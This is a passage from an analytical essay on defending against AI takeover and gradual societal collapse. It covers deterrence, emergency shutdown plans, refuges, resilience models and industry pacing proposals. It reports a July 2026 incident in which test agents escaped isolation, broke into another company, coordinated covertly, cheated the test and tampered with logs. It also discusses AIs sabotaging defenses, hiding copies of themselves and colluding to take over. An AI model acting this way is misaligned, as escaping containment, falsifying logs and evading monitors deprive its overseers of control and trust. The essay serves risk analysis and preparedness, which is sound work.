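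If this is right, even weak defenses could prevent an attack. Suppose an AI would lose everything if its attack failed, and it values its present position 95 percent as much as total victory. It will then attack only if its chance of success is above 95 percent. Defenses that lowered this chance from 99 to 90 percent would deter it, even though they would fail nine times out of ten in a real attack. They would not deter an AI that expected its developer to replace it next month, because it would have little to lose.

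Buterin thinks such defenses can succeed only if no single AI controls every police force and army, can disable everyone's computer defenses at once, or controls information so completely that nobody wants to resist. He thinks one AI may or may not come to control all the police and armies, depending on what governments choose in the next few years.

He is more optimistic about computer security than most experts. If only an attacker had a superintelligent tool for finding software flaws, the attacker would find many. But if everyone had such tools, developers could find the flaws before releasing their programs. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies couldn't secure the software that keeps people alive, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario assumes.

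To help people resist persuasion, he wants them to have AI systems that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. Anyone facing a super-persuader would then have the help of an analyzer only slightly less intelligent than it. He doubts that everyone could have such a system in time, but thinks it would help a great deal if politicians, officials and key programmers did.

### Who would control the defenses

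In the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo conceded that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in his scenario, and might be more like a war. He and his co-authors had kept the story simple partly to save words. He also agreed that good preparation could defeat any particular method of attack, if there were a friendly superintelligence and a company to build the defenses.

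In the race ending, neither exists. Kokotajlo imagines that during 2028 the leading companies and their AIs absorb, join or crush their competitors. Nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so misaligned AIs would develop the filters, security software and personal analyzers, and could sabotage all of them. He also argued that surviving the first strike would not be the same as winning the war. Even if hackers could not break into France's power grid, the country would still have to defeat a robot army built by the world's two largest economies.

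Tom Davidson doubted that the AIs could neglect useful defenses without anyone noticing. OpenBrain's employees could ask an AI for its 50 best ideas for protecting the world and ask human experts for theirs. If the AI missed an excellent idea, that would suggest it was holding back, and the company could train it to stop. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could fund many impressive projects and leave out the few that would stop it. Some employees might become suspicious, but they couldn't convince enough of their colleagues. Lukas Finnveden thought pressure from the whole company would make a substantial difference, and Kokotajlo accepted that this would be a different situation. In this scenario, the value of a technical defense depends on whether the people ordering it already distrust the AI building it.

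They also disagreed about how close a friendly AI would have to be to the leading AI. Kokotajlo feared that a six-month lag would be too long, and that a company would fall more than three months behind if it aligned its AI properly. Davidson replied that six months seemed manageable if the leading AI needed several years to build factories and robots. This is a good point about the *AI 2027* timeline, but less reassuring if the leading AI spends those six months sabotaging its competitor.

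Finnveden expected that several superintelligences, if all were misaligned, would overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils, so having more than one would not help. Davidson asked why none of them would side with people instead. One AI could expose the others in return for a reward, and people could use courts and contracts to make their promises to it believable. AIs that were breaking the law to seize power would have less reason to trust each other, and Davidson compared them to revolutionaries who turn on one another after they win.

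Finnveden liked the idea of offering deals to AIs, but thought humanity would probably not make a generous enough offer even if it would prevent a takeover. People might also be unable to tell which AI was telling the truth. Davidson pointed out that an AI might accept much less than a large share of the universe, and that a few people could make the offer without everyone's agreement. His argument is a reason to prepare such offers in advance, since people could hardly set up a trustworthy legal arrangement during an attack.

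Yudkowsky objected that people seldom build defenses before they need them. He asked why, if defensive AI will always stay ahead, nobody had built one to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots were already causing. Even after COVID-19, he added, governments had neither stopped laboratories from making viruses more dangerous nor invested heavily in protection. These examples support his view that people would be slow to use a defense, but they don't show that the defense would fail if used.

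Buterin's proposals depend mainly on people having a trustworthy AI almost as strong as the most dangerous one. Such an AI could design, check and repair the defenses faster than people could alone, which would make most of the proposals plausible. Without it, most of them would need the attacker's help. The computer scientist Abram Demski pointed out that even thousands of companies might not provide an independent AI, because they would all train their systems on similar data with similar methods.

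Partial protection can be worth having even if people are unlikely to have a trustworthy AI. Greenblatt's estimates imply about 4.1 billion expected deaths in a takeover. Suppose good defenses would halve that number if people had a trustworthy AI, and would otherwise do nothing. If the chance of having one is 10 percent, the defenses would save an expected 200 million or so lives in a takeover.

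### Disease defenses and refuges

Filters and rapid tests would also work against natural diseases and human terrorists. But Buterin's 18-fold reduction is a rough guess and assumes that people use all of the measures. If they only improved the air, each carrier in the example would still infect almost four people. An AI could also design a disease to get past the defenses. A commenter on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* imagined an AI that supplied filters that stopped every virus except its own.

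Equipment would be harder for an AI to undermine if many different companies made it and engineers could test it without the AI's help. An ordinary ultraviolet lamp can work against an attack that nobody understands. Even imperfect equipment could give a country time to close its borders, or keep alive the engineers who run the water supply.

Refuges would protect far fewer people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite a proposal for isolated, self-sufficient, continuously occupied underground refuges, so that nobody would need to reach them after a disaster began. They also cite Nick Beckstead's argument that new shelters would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already offer similar protection.

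Refuges are most useful if the attacker is gone or no longer cares about survivors. A refuge might save humanity from a disease that a reckless AI released before collapsing along with its power supply, but it would be nearly useless against an AI that had won and wanted everyone dead. In *AI 2027*, drones kill the people in bunkers, and the same commenter pointed out that an AI could keep a list of everyone who had prepared. Survivors who stayed hidden for decades would be no threat to the AI, and they would reveal themselves if they tried to rebuild.

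The value of refuges also depends heavily on one's view of extinction. Suppose refuges for 10,000 people have a one-in-1,000 chance of being the only thing that prevents human extinction. On an equivalence view, they save an expected ten lives, which would not justify a large budget, whereas on a further-loss view they save an expected thousandth of humanity's future.

### Warning and response in July 2026

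People have already had to respond to AI agents that escaped a test. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said that the agents were trying to solve the test and that it had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability.

There had been signs of trouble for two months. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison describes how an agent with an impossible task discovered in early May that it could leave files on an internal service. Other agents began using the service as a message board. In June, agents found a previously unknown flaw and took control of the service, and on July 4 they overloaded it. OpenAI canceled the stolen credentials, deleted the messages and fixed the flaw, but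 within days agents got out through another flaw in the same software.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorized message board between July 7 and 13. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheat, partly by tampering with logs. Willison recounts that OpenAI discovered its agents were behind the break-in only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials. Hugging Face had already canceled them because they had been used in the attack.

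The incident supports the objection that layers can fail together, since agents that escape a test and alter its logs weaken both prevention and detection. OpenAI concluded that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting attacks must be independent of one another. It also said that the monitoring it uses for its public products would have flagged the behavior as unsafe, so the failure was partly that OpenAI hadn't used a defense it already had.

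The repair on July 4 also shows why better tools for finding flaws don't immediately make software safer. Someone has to write and test each repair, then install it on every affected machine. If AI found 1,000 serious flaws a month in the software of hospitals and power stations, and engineers could repair only 200, the backlog would grow by 800 a month, and attackers could exploit any of those flaws they also found. Buterin's hope that developers will find every flaw before release applies to new programs, but most of the world would still be running old ones during a takeover in the next few years.

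His side also has some encouraging evidence. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reports that the company investigated the attack with GLM 5.2, an openly available model from another developer. The defenders had useful AI that the attacker's developer didn't control. But they used it to reconstruct an attack that had already happened, and the attacking agents weren't trying to take over the world.

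Outsiders had limited opportunity to learn from the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating it independently. The Decoder reports that METR, where Wijk and Cotra work, wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

### Emergency plans for loss of control

Plans for such emergencies have only recently begun to appear. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts from the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition, under which AI systems are out of control if nobody controls them and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". Emergency plans can help only while control can still be regained. Before an emergency, governments can try to keep more situations recoverable, for example by giving power stations physical shutdown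 switches that no software can override.

Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to accidents and hostile systems. If many AI systems accidentally set each other off, automatic circuit breakers could disconnect them, much as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. A hostile AI would adapt, so authorities would need a series of increasingly severe measures, from isolating one data center to shutting down networks and finally cutting off electricity. They would also have to destroy the AI before restoring service, because it could have hidden copies of itself on household devices, with a program to restart it once the news reported that the emergency was over.

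Shutting down electricity could itself kill an enormous number of people. Gruetzemacher suggests using a measure only when the expected damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the measure would do. In numbers, a shutdown is worth ordering if

q × D > K

where q is the chance that it would prevent a catastrophe, D is the number of people the catastrophe would kill, and K is the number the shutdown would kill. If D is 800 million and K is 8 million, leaders should act when q is above 1 percent. If food stocks and hospital generators cut K to 2 million, they could act at 0.25 percent, perhaps days earlier. Supplies that would do nothing to stop an AI directly could therefore make it easier to stop. Gruetzemacher adds that they might also deter an AI, because it would have more reason to believe that people would really cut the power.

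Colgan and colleagues found that, at present, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut power to a rogue AI quickly. In their scenario, a mid-sized firm's hacking agent breaks into several hundred organizations, including hospitals, while sending its owner false logs. Officials would have to find the computers it was running on and probably get a court order. Even after they cut the power, backup generators could keep the agent running, as they did for data centers in two recent events when the grid connection failed. If the agent could move to other computers faster than officials could act, cutting the power probably wouldn't work.

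Governments have started to prepare, but unevenly. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan now lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control appears in a California law, a US Senate bill and a European Union code of practice. The Future Society, a nonprofit, says that California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, but that the United States has no federal plan for responding to a dangerous system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

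Some preparation is rehearsal, such as RAND's exercises in which participants act as senior American security officials during an AI crisis. The British institute Chatham House recommends ready-made procedures that international organizations could use without waiting for states to negotiate a treaty. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies are planning too, and that many people in the industry expect a major incident within six to 12 months. The planning Curi describes focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, who might impose strict laws after a disaster. That could improve the laws, but it wouldn't help anyone find or isolate a rogue system.

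Emergency plans would probably help most against an AI that was dangerous but not yet superintelligent, or one that attacked too early. They would do little against an AI like Consensus-1, whose hosts trust it and have given it control of the army. As with refuges, any estimate of the plans' value has to include the many takeover attempts that might fail as well as the few that might succeed.

### When delaying failure makes it worse

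Some philosophers think protection could be harmful even if it works for a while. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a paper subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?", compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only help her reach a height from which the fall would kill her, so it would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

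1. AI will eventually suffer a safety failure, such as an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false.

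Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety depends on fallible people, that near-perfect reliability gets harder and harder to achieve, and that a brief lapse would be enough to cause disaster. These are reasons to expect some failure eventually, but they don't make it certain. People could also stop building more powerful systems.

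Another reply is that the first failure isn't all that matters. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, we obviously should, even though the first successful attack will then be the larger one on the town. They answer that AI disasters may not be independent in this way, since a small one might lead people to prevent a larger one. People could learn from a large first failure too, but Cappelen and colleagues think they would learn too slowly to keep up with AI.

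Partial mitigation challenges the second premise, since a net under the climber would make a higher fall less dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary measures, such as developing an antiviral drug, can be valuable, but they warn that mitigation may also affect the timing of AI's failure. Suppose the damage doubles every year, so that a failure after three years kills 8 million people. If mitigation instead made failure equally likely after one year or after five, the average delay would still be three years, but expected deaths would rise to 17 million, the average of 2 million for the early failure and 32 million for the late one.

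Under the same assumption, a measure that delays failure by one year must prevent more than half of the resulting deaths to do any good overall, and one that delays failure by three years must prevent more than seven-eighths. A measure that causes no delay is worthwhile if it prevents any deaths. Air filters, food stocks and hospital generators don't make AI more powerful, so they pass this test unless they make people feel safe enough to develop AI faster.

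The second premise is also weaker if a failure would already kill everyone. Delaying the failure by a year can't raise the death toll among people now alive, and it gives eight billion people another year of life. Cappelen and colleagues recognize that the climber's fall gets no worse above some height, but they suggest that the harm from AI might have no such limit, since AI could torture people instead of killing them. Someone who fears that outcome more than extinction has a stronger reason to worry about delay.

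The July 2026 incident fits this argument in one respect. If OpenAI's test environment had been secure enough to hold those agents, the first escape might have come later, from a more capable model. But applied consistently, the argument also implies that OpenAI should not have repaired the environment afterward, because the repair would delay the next escape. Leaving it unrepaired would lose most of the benefit of an early failure, which is the chance to fix what went wrong.

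## What partial protection is worth in a gradual collapse

Partial protection has more time to work in a gradual collapse than in a sudden takeover. Small measures can also achieve more, because a society that repairs damage almost as fast as it occurs needs only a little help to keep going.

### A simple model of resilience

Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100, and the society fails when it falls to 40. Each year AI-driven harms take away 8 points and repairs restore 5, so the society loses 3 points a year and fails after 20 years. If d is the yearly damage and r the yearly repair, and d is larger than r, its lifetime in years is

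T = 60 / (d − r)

Cutting the damage from 8 points a year to 7 extends the society's life from 20 years to 30. Cutting the damage to 6 extends its life to 60 years, and at 5 the society never fails. Raising repair from 5 points a year to 7 would have the same effect as cutting the damage to 6.

Small measures have such large effects only when damage and repair are nearly equal. If the yearly damage were 25 points, the society would last three years, and cutting the damage by 2 points would add only four months.

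The model also leaves out sudden shocks. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year of a major cyberattack or war that causes a loss of 30 points.

| Yearly damage | Lifetime without shocks | Chance of lasting 20 years | Chance of lasting 60 years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 20 years | 67% | 0% |
| 6 | 60 years | 94% | 30% |
| 5 | Unlimited | 94% | 66% |

The society that would never have failed can now survive only one shock. The second will destroy it, after a century on average.

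The society would be even more fragile if damage made repair harder, as Kasirzadeh expects. Suppose people restore 5 percent of its current resilience each year, instead of a fixed 5 points. When resilience is 100, this still offsets the yearly damage of 5 points. After one shock, they restore only 3.5 points in the first year and less each year after that, so the society fails within 15 years even without a second shock. Outside help worth 30 points would save it immediately after the shock, but ten years later it would need 49 points.

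### Finding the weak points

Nobody can measure a real society's resilience on a scale of 100, so governments would first have to find out what is weakening. Kasirzadeh thinks they could easily miss it, because experts on social harms and experts on catastrophes use different categories and methods. Dangers can then build up in the gaps between the two fields. She calls this "the risk fragmentation problem".

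She proposes two levels of oversight. For gradual collapse, agencies would each watch one sector, such as finance or energy, and share data about problems that spread between sectors. For sudden takeover, central authorities would oversee the most advanced AI, with international monitoring and emergency plans similar to those for nuclear weapons.

Monitoring would slow a collapse only if the agencies could act on what they found, for example by preventing hospitals and power companies from all relying on the same AI model. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that so many small, interacting harms are impossible to track. She answers that the complexity is real and is a reason to develop better monitoring. Her answer shows why monitoring would be useful, but not that anyone could do it well enough.

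Financial regulation offers a partial precedent. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares gradual collapse to a banking crisis. Decades of deregulation let banks hold less cash. A bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so shortages didn't lead to stricter rules. Eventually the banks held so little cash that a shock could cause many of them to fail at once.

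Central banks now rely more on stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. Governments could test other institutions similarly, for example by checking whether a hospital could treat patients for a week without its AI systems. Such tests could reveal weaknesses that don't affect everyday performance, and fixing them early would reduce the harm from the next shock.

### Protecting human influence

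Gradual disempowerment needs different remedies, because institutions may work well while people lose their say in them. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence, strengthening human control, and studying how to align a whole society with human interests.

Besides the economic and political measures described earlier, they suggest tracking how much popular culture people still create, how close people's relationships with AI become, and AI's part in lobbying and financial regulation, where power in one area can become power in another. Like Kasirzadeh's monitoring, these measurements would provide only a warning.

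Limits on AI could slow the loss of human influence. Laws could require a person to approve critical decisions, or restrict AI ownership of property. Governments could tax income from AI and use the money to keep people working in important sectors.

Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more a limit costs, the more reason companies have to evade it and the further a cautious country falls behind. If a limit reduced a country's annual growth by one percentage point, its economy would be about 40 percent smaller after 50 years than without the limit. Temporary limits could still give people time to find something better.

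Stronger human control could restore some of the influence people had already lost. Kulveit and colleagues suggest making democratic procedures faster and more representative, and requiring that people be able to understand AI's work in areas such as law and science. They also suggest AI delegates that argue for a person's interests, and better forecasting tools for seeing where a policy would lead.

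Each of these could go wrong. Giving voters more direct power might not help if AI had already distorted public opinion. If the state regulated AI-made culture to prevent this, it would gain more power over what its citizens believed. AI delegates would have to be loyal to the people they represented, and people who relied on them heavily might stop following politics. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

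### Food, power and the ability to turn back

Secure supplies of food and power would reduce the harm from a shock, though they wouldn't stop AI from eroding trust or replacing workers. Power companies could divide their grids into sections that can run separately, and train crews to restart them by hand. Radio networks that don't need the internet would help officials coordinate repairs. Governments could prepare the rationing and alternative crops that Rivers, Hinge and colleagues studied for a nuclear winter.

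Suppose these preparations halve the loss from each shock in the model, to 15 points. The society that balances damage and repair can then survive three shocks instead of one, and its chance of failing within 60 years falls from 34 percent to about 3 percent. But a society that loses a point a year still has a 70 percent chance of failing in that time, because even one of these smaller shocks would use up its margin. Preparation would delay its failure, but preventing it would also require reducing the yearly damage.

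Other measures preserve people's ability to change course. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne warn of "points of no return". As people build AI into their personal lives, culture and economy, they find it harder to resist further development. Governments could issue permits for AI that expire unless officials renew them, or require essential services to keep staff who can work without it.

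Keeping these skills would cost money. Few people learn skills they expect AI to replace, so governments might have to pay for training that no employer wants. The training may look wasteful for years, and its value would become clear only if people needed to take back control.

### Recovery after a collapse

A society that fails might still recover, in which case its collapse would not be an existential catastrophe.

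The historical evidence is fairly encouraging. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to half of Europe's people in the 14th century, and the population took around two centuries to recover, but European civilization continued. Luisa Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, considered worse disasters. She thought humanity would be very unlikely to die out within a generation even if 90 percent of people died, infrastructure suffered major damage and the climate changed severely. With 99.99 percent dead, she still thought extinction fairly unlikely, partly because survivors could live on stored supplies while they learned to produce their own.

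Survivors might not rebuild an industrial civilization. Earlier generations have already used much of the most accessible coal and oil, though survivors could salvage metal, machines and books. No past collapse closely resembles a worldwide one. Europeans after the Black Death had neighbors to trade with and knew how to farm without electricity, but a worldwide collapse might leave nobody to send help.

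A long decline could make recovery harder than a sudden disaster would, because people might already have used up their reserves and forgotten how to do work that AI had taken over. Seed banks, printed manuals, simple tools and practical training could help them rebuild. These preparations are useful mainly because they shorten the hardship after a collapse and make a permanent loss less likely. They do nothing to slow the collapse itself and may save few people at first.

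Survivors would also have to avoid repeating the disaster. Cappelen and his co-authors expect that survivors would agree to ban AI permanently if it killed half of humanity. But they note that none of their examples of societies learning from accidents has lasted close to a thousand years. A society could therefore recover fully and later build the same technology again.

### Survival stories and precaution

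Two of the philosophers who compared AI to a doomed rock climber, Cappelen and Hawthorne, also wrote *AI Survival Stories* with Simon Goldstein. They describe four main ways in which humanity could survive for thousands of years:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this, partly because AI could help to improve AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful. Countries and companies would have to stop racing each other.
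- Alignment: powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy humanity. But it might compete with people for resources or resist their control.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Over a thousand years, even a 0.1 percent yearly chance of failure would add up to a 63 percent chance of disaster.

They treat these as four layers of safety, only one of which has to succeed. If each layer has a 50 percent chance of success when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. If each has only a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of destruction is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent.

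Vredenburgh objects that success in one layer may not end the danger. Even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, companies could still put existing systems into banks, armies and government offices until society became fragile. If each way of surviving still left a 5 percent chance of gradual collapse, the 50 percent estimates would imply a total risk of about 11 percent instead of 6.25 percent.

Vredenburgh also argues for a wider definition of what humanity has to survive. Cappelen and colleagues' definition covers extinction, a drastic fall in population and a severe loss of personal autonomy. She would add a future in which AI takes so many resources that people's lives go very badly on average, which could happen without a massacre or a sudden loss of freedom.

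The difference matters for precaution. The precautionary principle roughly tells decision-makers to avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh, drawing on the philosopher Johanna Thoma, points out that what the principle rules out depends on whether they judge choices one at a time or together. Suppose a government rejects anything with more than a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each new use of AI has a 0.01 percent chance. The government would allow each use on its own, but a thousand of them together carry a risk of about 9.5 percent.

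This diffuses responsibility. Each company can truthfully say that its product made little difference, and each regulator can approve a product for the same reason. The precautionary principle doesn't specify which scale to use. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will choose the longer view, given how they have dealt with climate change.

One solution would be to set a limit on total risk and make each new use count against it, much as a carbon budget limits total emissions. Somebody would then be responsible for the total risk. The limit would be hard to calculate, though, because the risk from one system depends on what the others are doing.

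### Buying time in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter saying that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signers asked the US government to help develop tools for a coordinated slowdown and did not ask for slower development now.

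The letter followed the escape of OpenAI's agents that month. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), citing that incident and the faster progress of AI. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behavior from such weak models. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment. The time would also let the public debate how society should use AI.

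In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced systems. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that under his plan, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

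Anthropic has started with limited delays. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, and that it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

The resilience model gives a rough idea of how much such waits might matter. Suppose a company completes a new model every 180 days, a wait adds its full length to that cycle, and the yearly damage to society falls in proportion to the number of models completed each year. A 14-day wait would reduce the damage from 8 points to 7.4 and extend the society's life from 20 years to about 25. A 60-day wait would reduce the damage to 6 points and extend the society's life to 60 years.

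Those assumptions are generous. Developers could do other useful work during the wait, and much of the damage in a gradual collapse could come from models that companies had already released. Pacing would help more if governments used the time to prepare. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying after the July incident that companies may have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden".

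The prisoner's dilemma in that title is the main practical obstacle. All the companies might be safer if everyone slowed down, but each could gain by continuing while its rivals waited. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a shared pace. Amodei thinks some forms of cooperation would need government support because they are legally difficult.

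Some critics say Dario Amodei's plan does too little, while others say it serves his own company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports parts of the plan but calls even Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate" and argues that the company encourages others to race by racing itself. White House adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies are shaping the rules to benefit themselves. Leading companies could afford audits more easily than smaller rivals. This supports letting independent officials set the rules, but it doesn't show that waiting would be useless.

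### When relief prolongs the decline

Partial protection can make people less alarmed about a problem that is still getting worse. Cappelen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans more powerful AI. In 2040, a stronger system gets past the same safeguards and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, the survivors might have acted in time.

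They propose "accident leveraging", which means using accidents and near-accidents to build support for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let every accident happen. They think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers couldn't prevent a repeat with a small adjustment. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 injured nobody but greatly hindered the building of new reactors, whereas no country has banned cars, which kill more than a million people a year.

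A gradual collapse may not produce a useful accident. As in the banking example, the rest of the system may absorb each small failure until it no longer can. Vredenburgh therefore thinks that when harm accumulates, accidents are less likely to lead to a ban in time, which strengthens the case for stress tests.

She also sees a moral problem with hoping for accidents. If a regulator keeps safety rules weak so that a disaster will persuade the public, it uses the victims as a means of saving others. Letting an accident happen for some other reason might avoid this objection, but humanity would then be relying on luck, because the accident would have to be bad enough to change policy but not so bad that it ended civilization.

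The July 2026 incident shows that people can respond to a warning without mass deaths, which gives some support to the idea that they can learn from smaller failures. Nobody was hurt, but the incident led OpenAI to pause its own training and Amodei to call for a slower pace. However, it hasn't led to a ban, and it was a dramatic break-in, unlike the slow loss of a skill or an institution.

Relief could still slow a decline that nobody can stop. In the model, cutting the damage from 8 points to 6 postpones failure from year 20 to year 60. For eight billion people, those 40 years add up to 320 billion years of life in a working society. Those years would be worth much less under growing repression.

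The delay also gives people more time to find a lasting solution. If they have a 2 percent chance of finding one each year, their overall chance is 33 percent over 20 years and 70 percent over 60. Relief that made them complacent could cancel this gain. If the yearly chance fell to 0.5 percent, their overall chance over 60 years would be only 26 percent, less than the 33 percent they would have had over 20 years without the relief.

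### When nothing breaks

In a gradual disempowerment, measures to strengthen society might have nothing to repair, because food and electricity supplies would continue while people lost their influence. On the model's scale, resilience could remain at 100 throughout.

Stronger institutions might make the problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the harshest economies and governments of the past depended on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Collapse therefore limited how badly rulers could treat everyone else. If AI could keep power stations and police forces running without human help, backup systems might protect a government from its own citizens.

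A backup's value therefore depends on who controls it as well as whether it works. A local power supply that residents can operate would help them survive a blackout and make them less dependent on a distant AI-run company. If only the company's AI could operate it, the supply would still protect them from the blackout but give them no more control.

Emergency supplies can't replace political measures. People who had lost their influence would need a way to change the decisions that affected them, even when the economy was doing well. Societies could try to keep that ability by making new grants of power to AI temporary and regularly practicing how to revoke them.

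## How the process changes the ranking of risks

Governments and charities can't pay for every protective measure, so they have to compare measures that make a catastrophe less likely with measures that make it less bad. The comparison depends on how much they think the future is worth, and on whether survivors could recover.

### Adding up what a measure achieves

Let p_i be the probability of scenario i, and V_i the total loss it would cause. That loss is

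V_i = D_i + S_i + F_i

where D_i is the deaths, S_i is the suffering over time and F_i is the lost future. A measure can lower the scenario's probability by Δp_i, reduce its loss by ΔV_i, or do both. Its gain is

Gain = Σ (Δp_i × V_i) + Σ (p_i × ΔV_i)

where Σ means adding up over all scenarios. The first sum is the value of prevention, and the second is the value of partial mitigation. If a measure changes both the probability and the loss in one scenario, p_i in the second sum is the probability that remains, because nobody benefits from a milder version of a catastrophe that no longer happens.

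Treating extinction as instantaneous makes the second sum zero. There would be no time to relieve suffering and no survivors who could recover, so ΔV_i is zero whatever anyone does. If every extinction is also equally bad, the best measure is the one that lowers the total probability most. This follows from these assumptions alone, without any evidence about how well food stocks or shutdown plans would work.

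An invented example shows how much the second sum can matter. The unit is a billion life-equivalents, meaning the deaths of a billion people or suffering that is just as bad. Measure X lowers the chance of a sudden extinction from 4 to 3 percent. That extinction would cost 8 units for the people now alive, plus E for the future that would never happen. Measure Y halves the harm from a gradual collapse, which has a 4 percent chance of happening and would cost 4 units in deaths and 2 in suffering. X and Y cost the same. Their gains are

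X: 0.01 × (8 + E) = 0.08 + 0.01E

Y: 0.04 × (2 + 1) = 0.12

Y is better only if E is below 4, that is, if losing the whole future is less than half as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. Ranking by extinction probability would always put X first, because Y doesn't change any of the probabilities.

Y might also help survivors recover. Suppose a quarter of such collapses would end in extinction without Y. If Y lowered that share to 20 percent, its benefit would grow by 0.04 × 0.05 × E, or 0.002E, and the threshold would rise to 5.

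| Share of collapses that end in extinction with Y | Gain from Y | Y is better than X if |
|---:|---:|---|
| 25% (no change) | 0.12 | E is below 4 |
| 20% | 0.12 + 0.002E | E is below 5 |
| 10% | 0.12 + 0.006E | E is below 10 |
| 5% | 0.12 + 0.008E | E is below 20 |
| 0% | 0.12 + 0.01E | Always |

Costs matter as much as gains. If Y cost twice as much as X, the same money would buy only half of Y's gain, and X would be the better choice even if we gave the future no weight.

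### If the future is enormous

Bostrom and others have long argued that far more people could live in the future than are alive today. Parfit thought the Earth would remain habitable for at least another billion years. If a billion people lived on it at any one time, each for a hundred years, there would be 10 million billion future lives, so E would be 10 million. Estimates that include space settlement are much higher. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by Greaves and MacAskill, uses 10²⁴ expected future lives, which would make E a million billion.

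With E at 10 million, X gains about 100,000 units. The version of Y that lowers the extinction share to 20 percent gains about 20,000, of which 0.12 comes from the deaths and suffering it prevents. On these numbers, 0.12 is too small to affect the ranking, and no realistic correction for how painful a catastrophe is would change that. Even someone who gave humanity only a one-in-a-million chance of such a future would put E at 10, and X would still rank above this version of Y.

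The process still matters on this view, mainly because it affects whether humanity has a future after a catastrophe. Nearly all of Y's 20,000 units come from survivors recovering after a collapse instead of dying out. Y would be as good a use of money as X if it cost a fifth as much.

### If survivors never catch up

The argument from an enormous future also assumes that humanity would recover from any catastrophe short of extinction. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept for the sake of argument that all good lives count equally, no matter when people live them, and that most of them lie in the far future. They then ask whether the population would recover.

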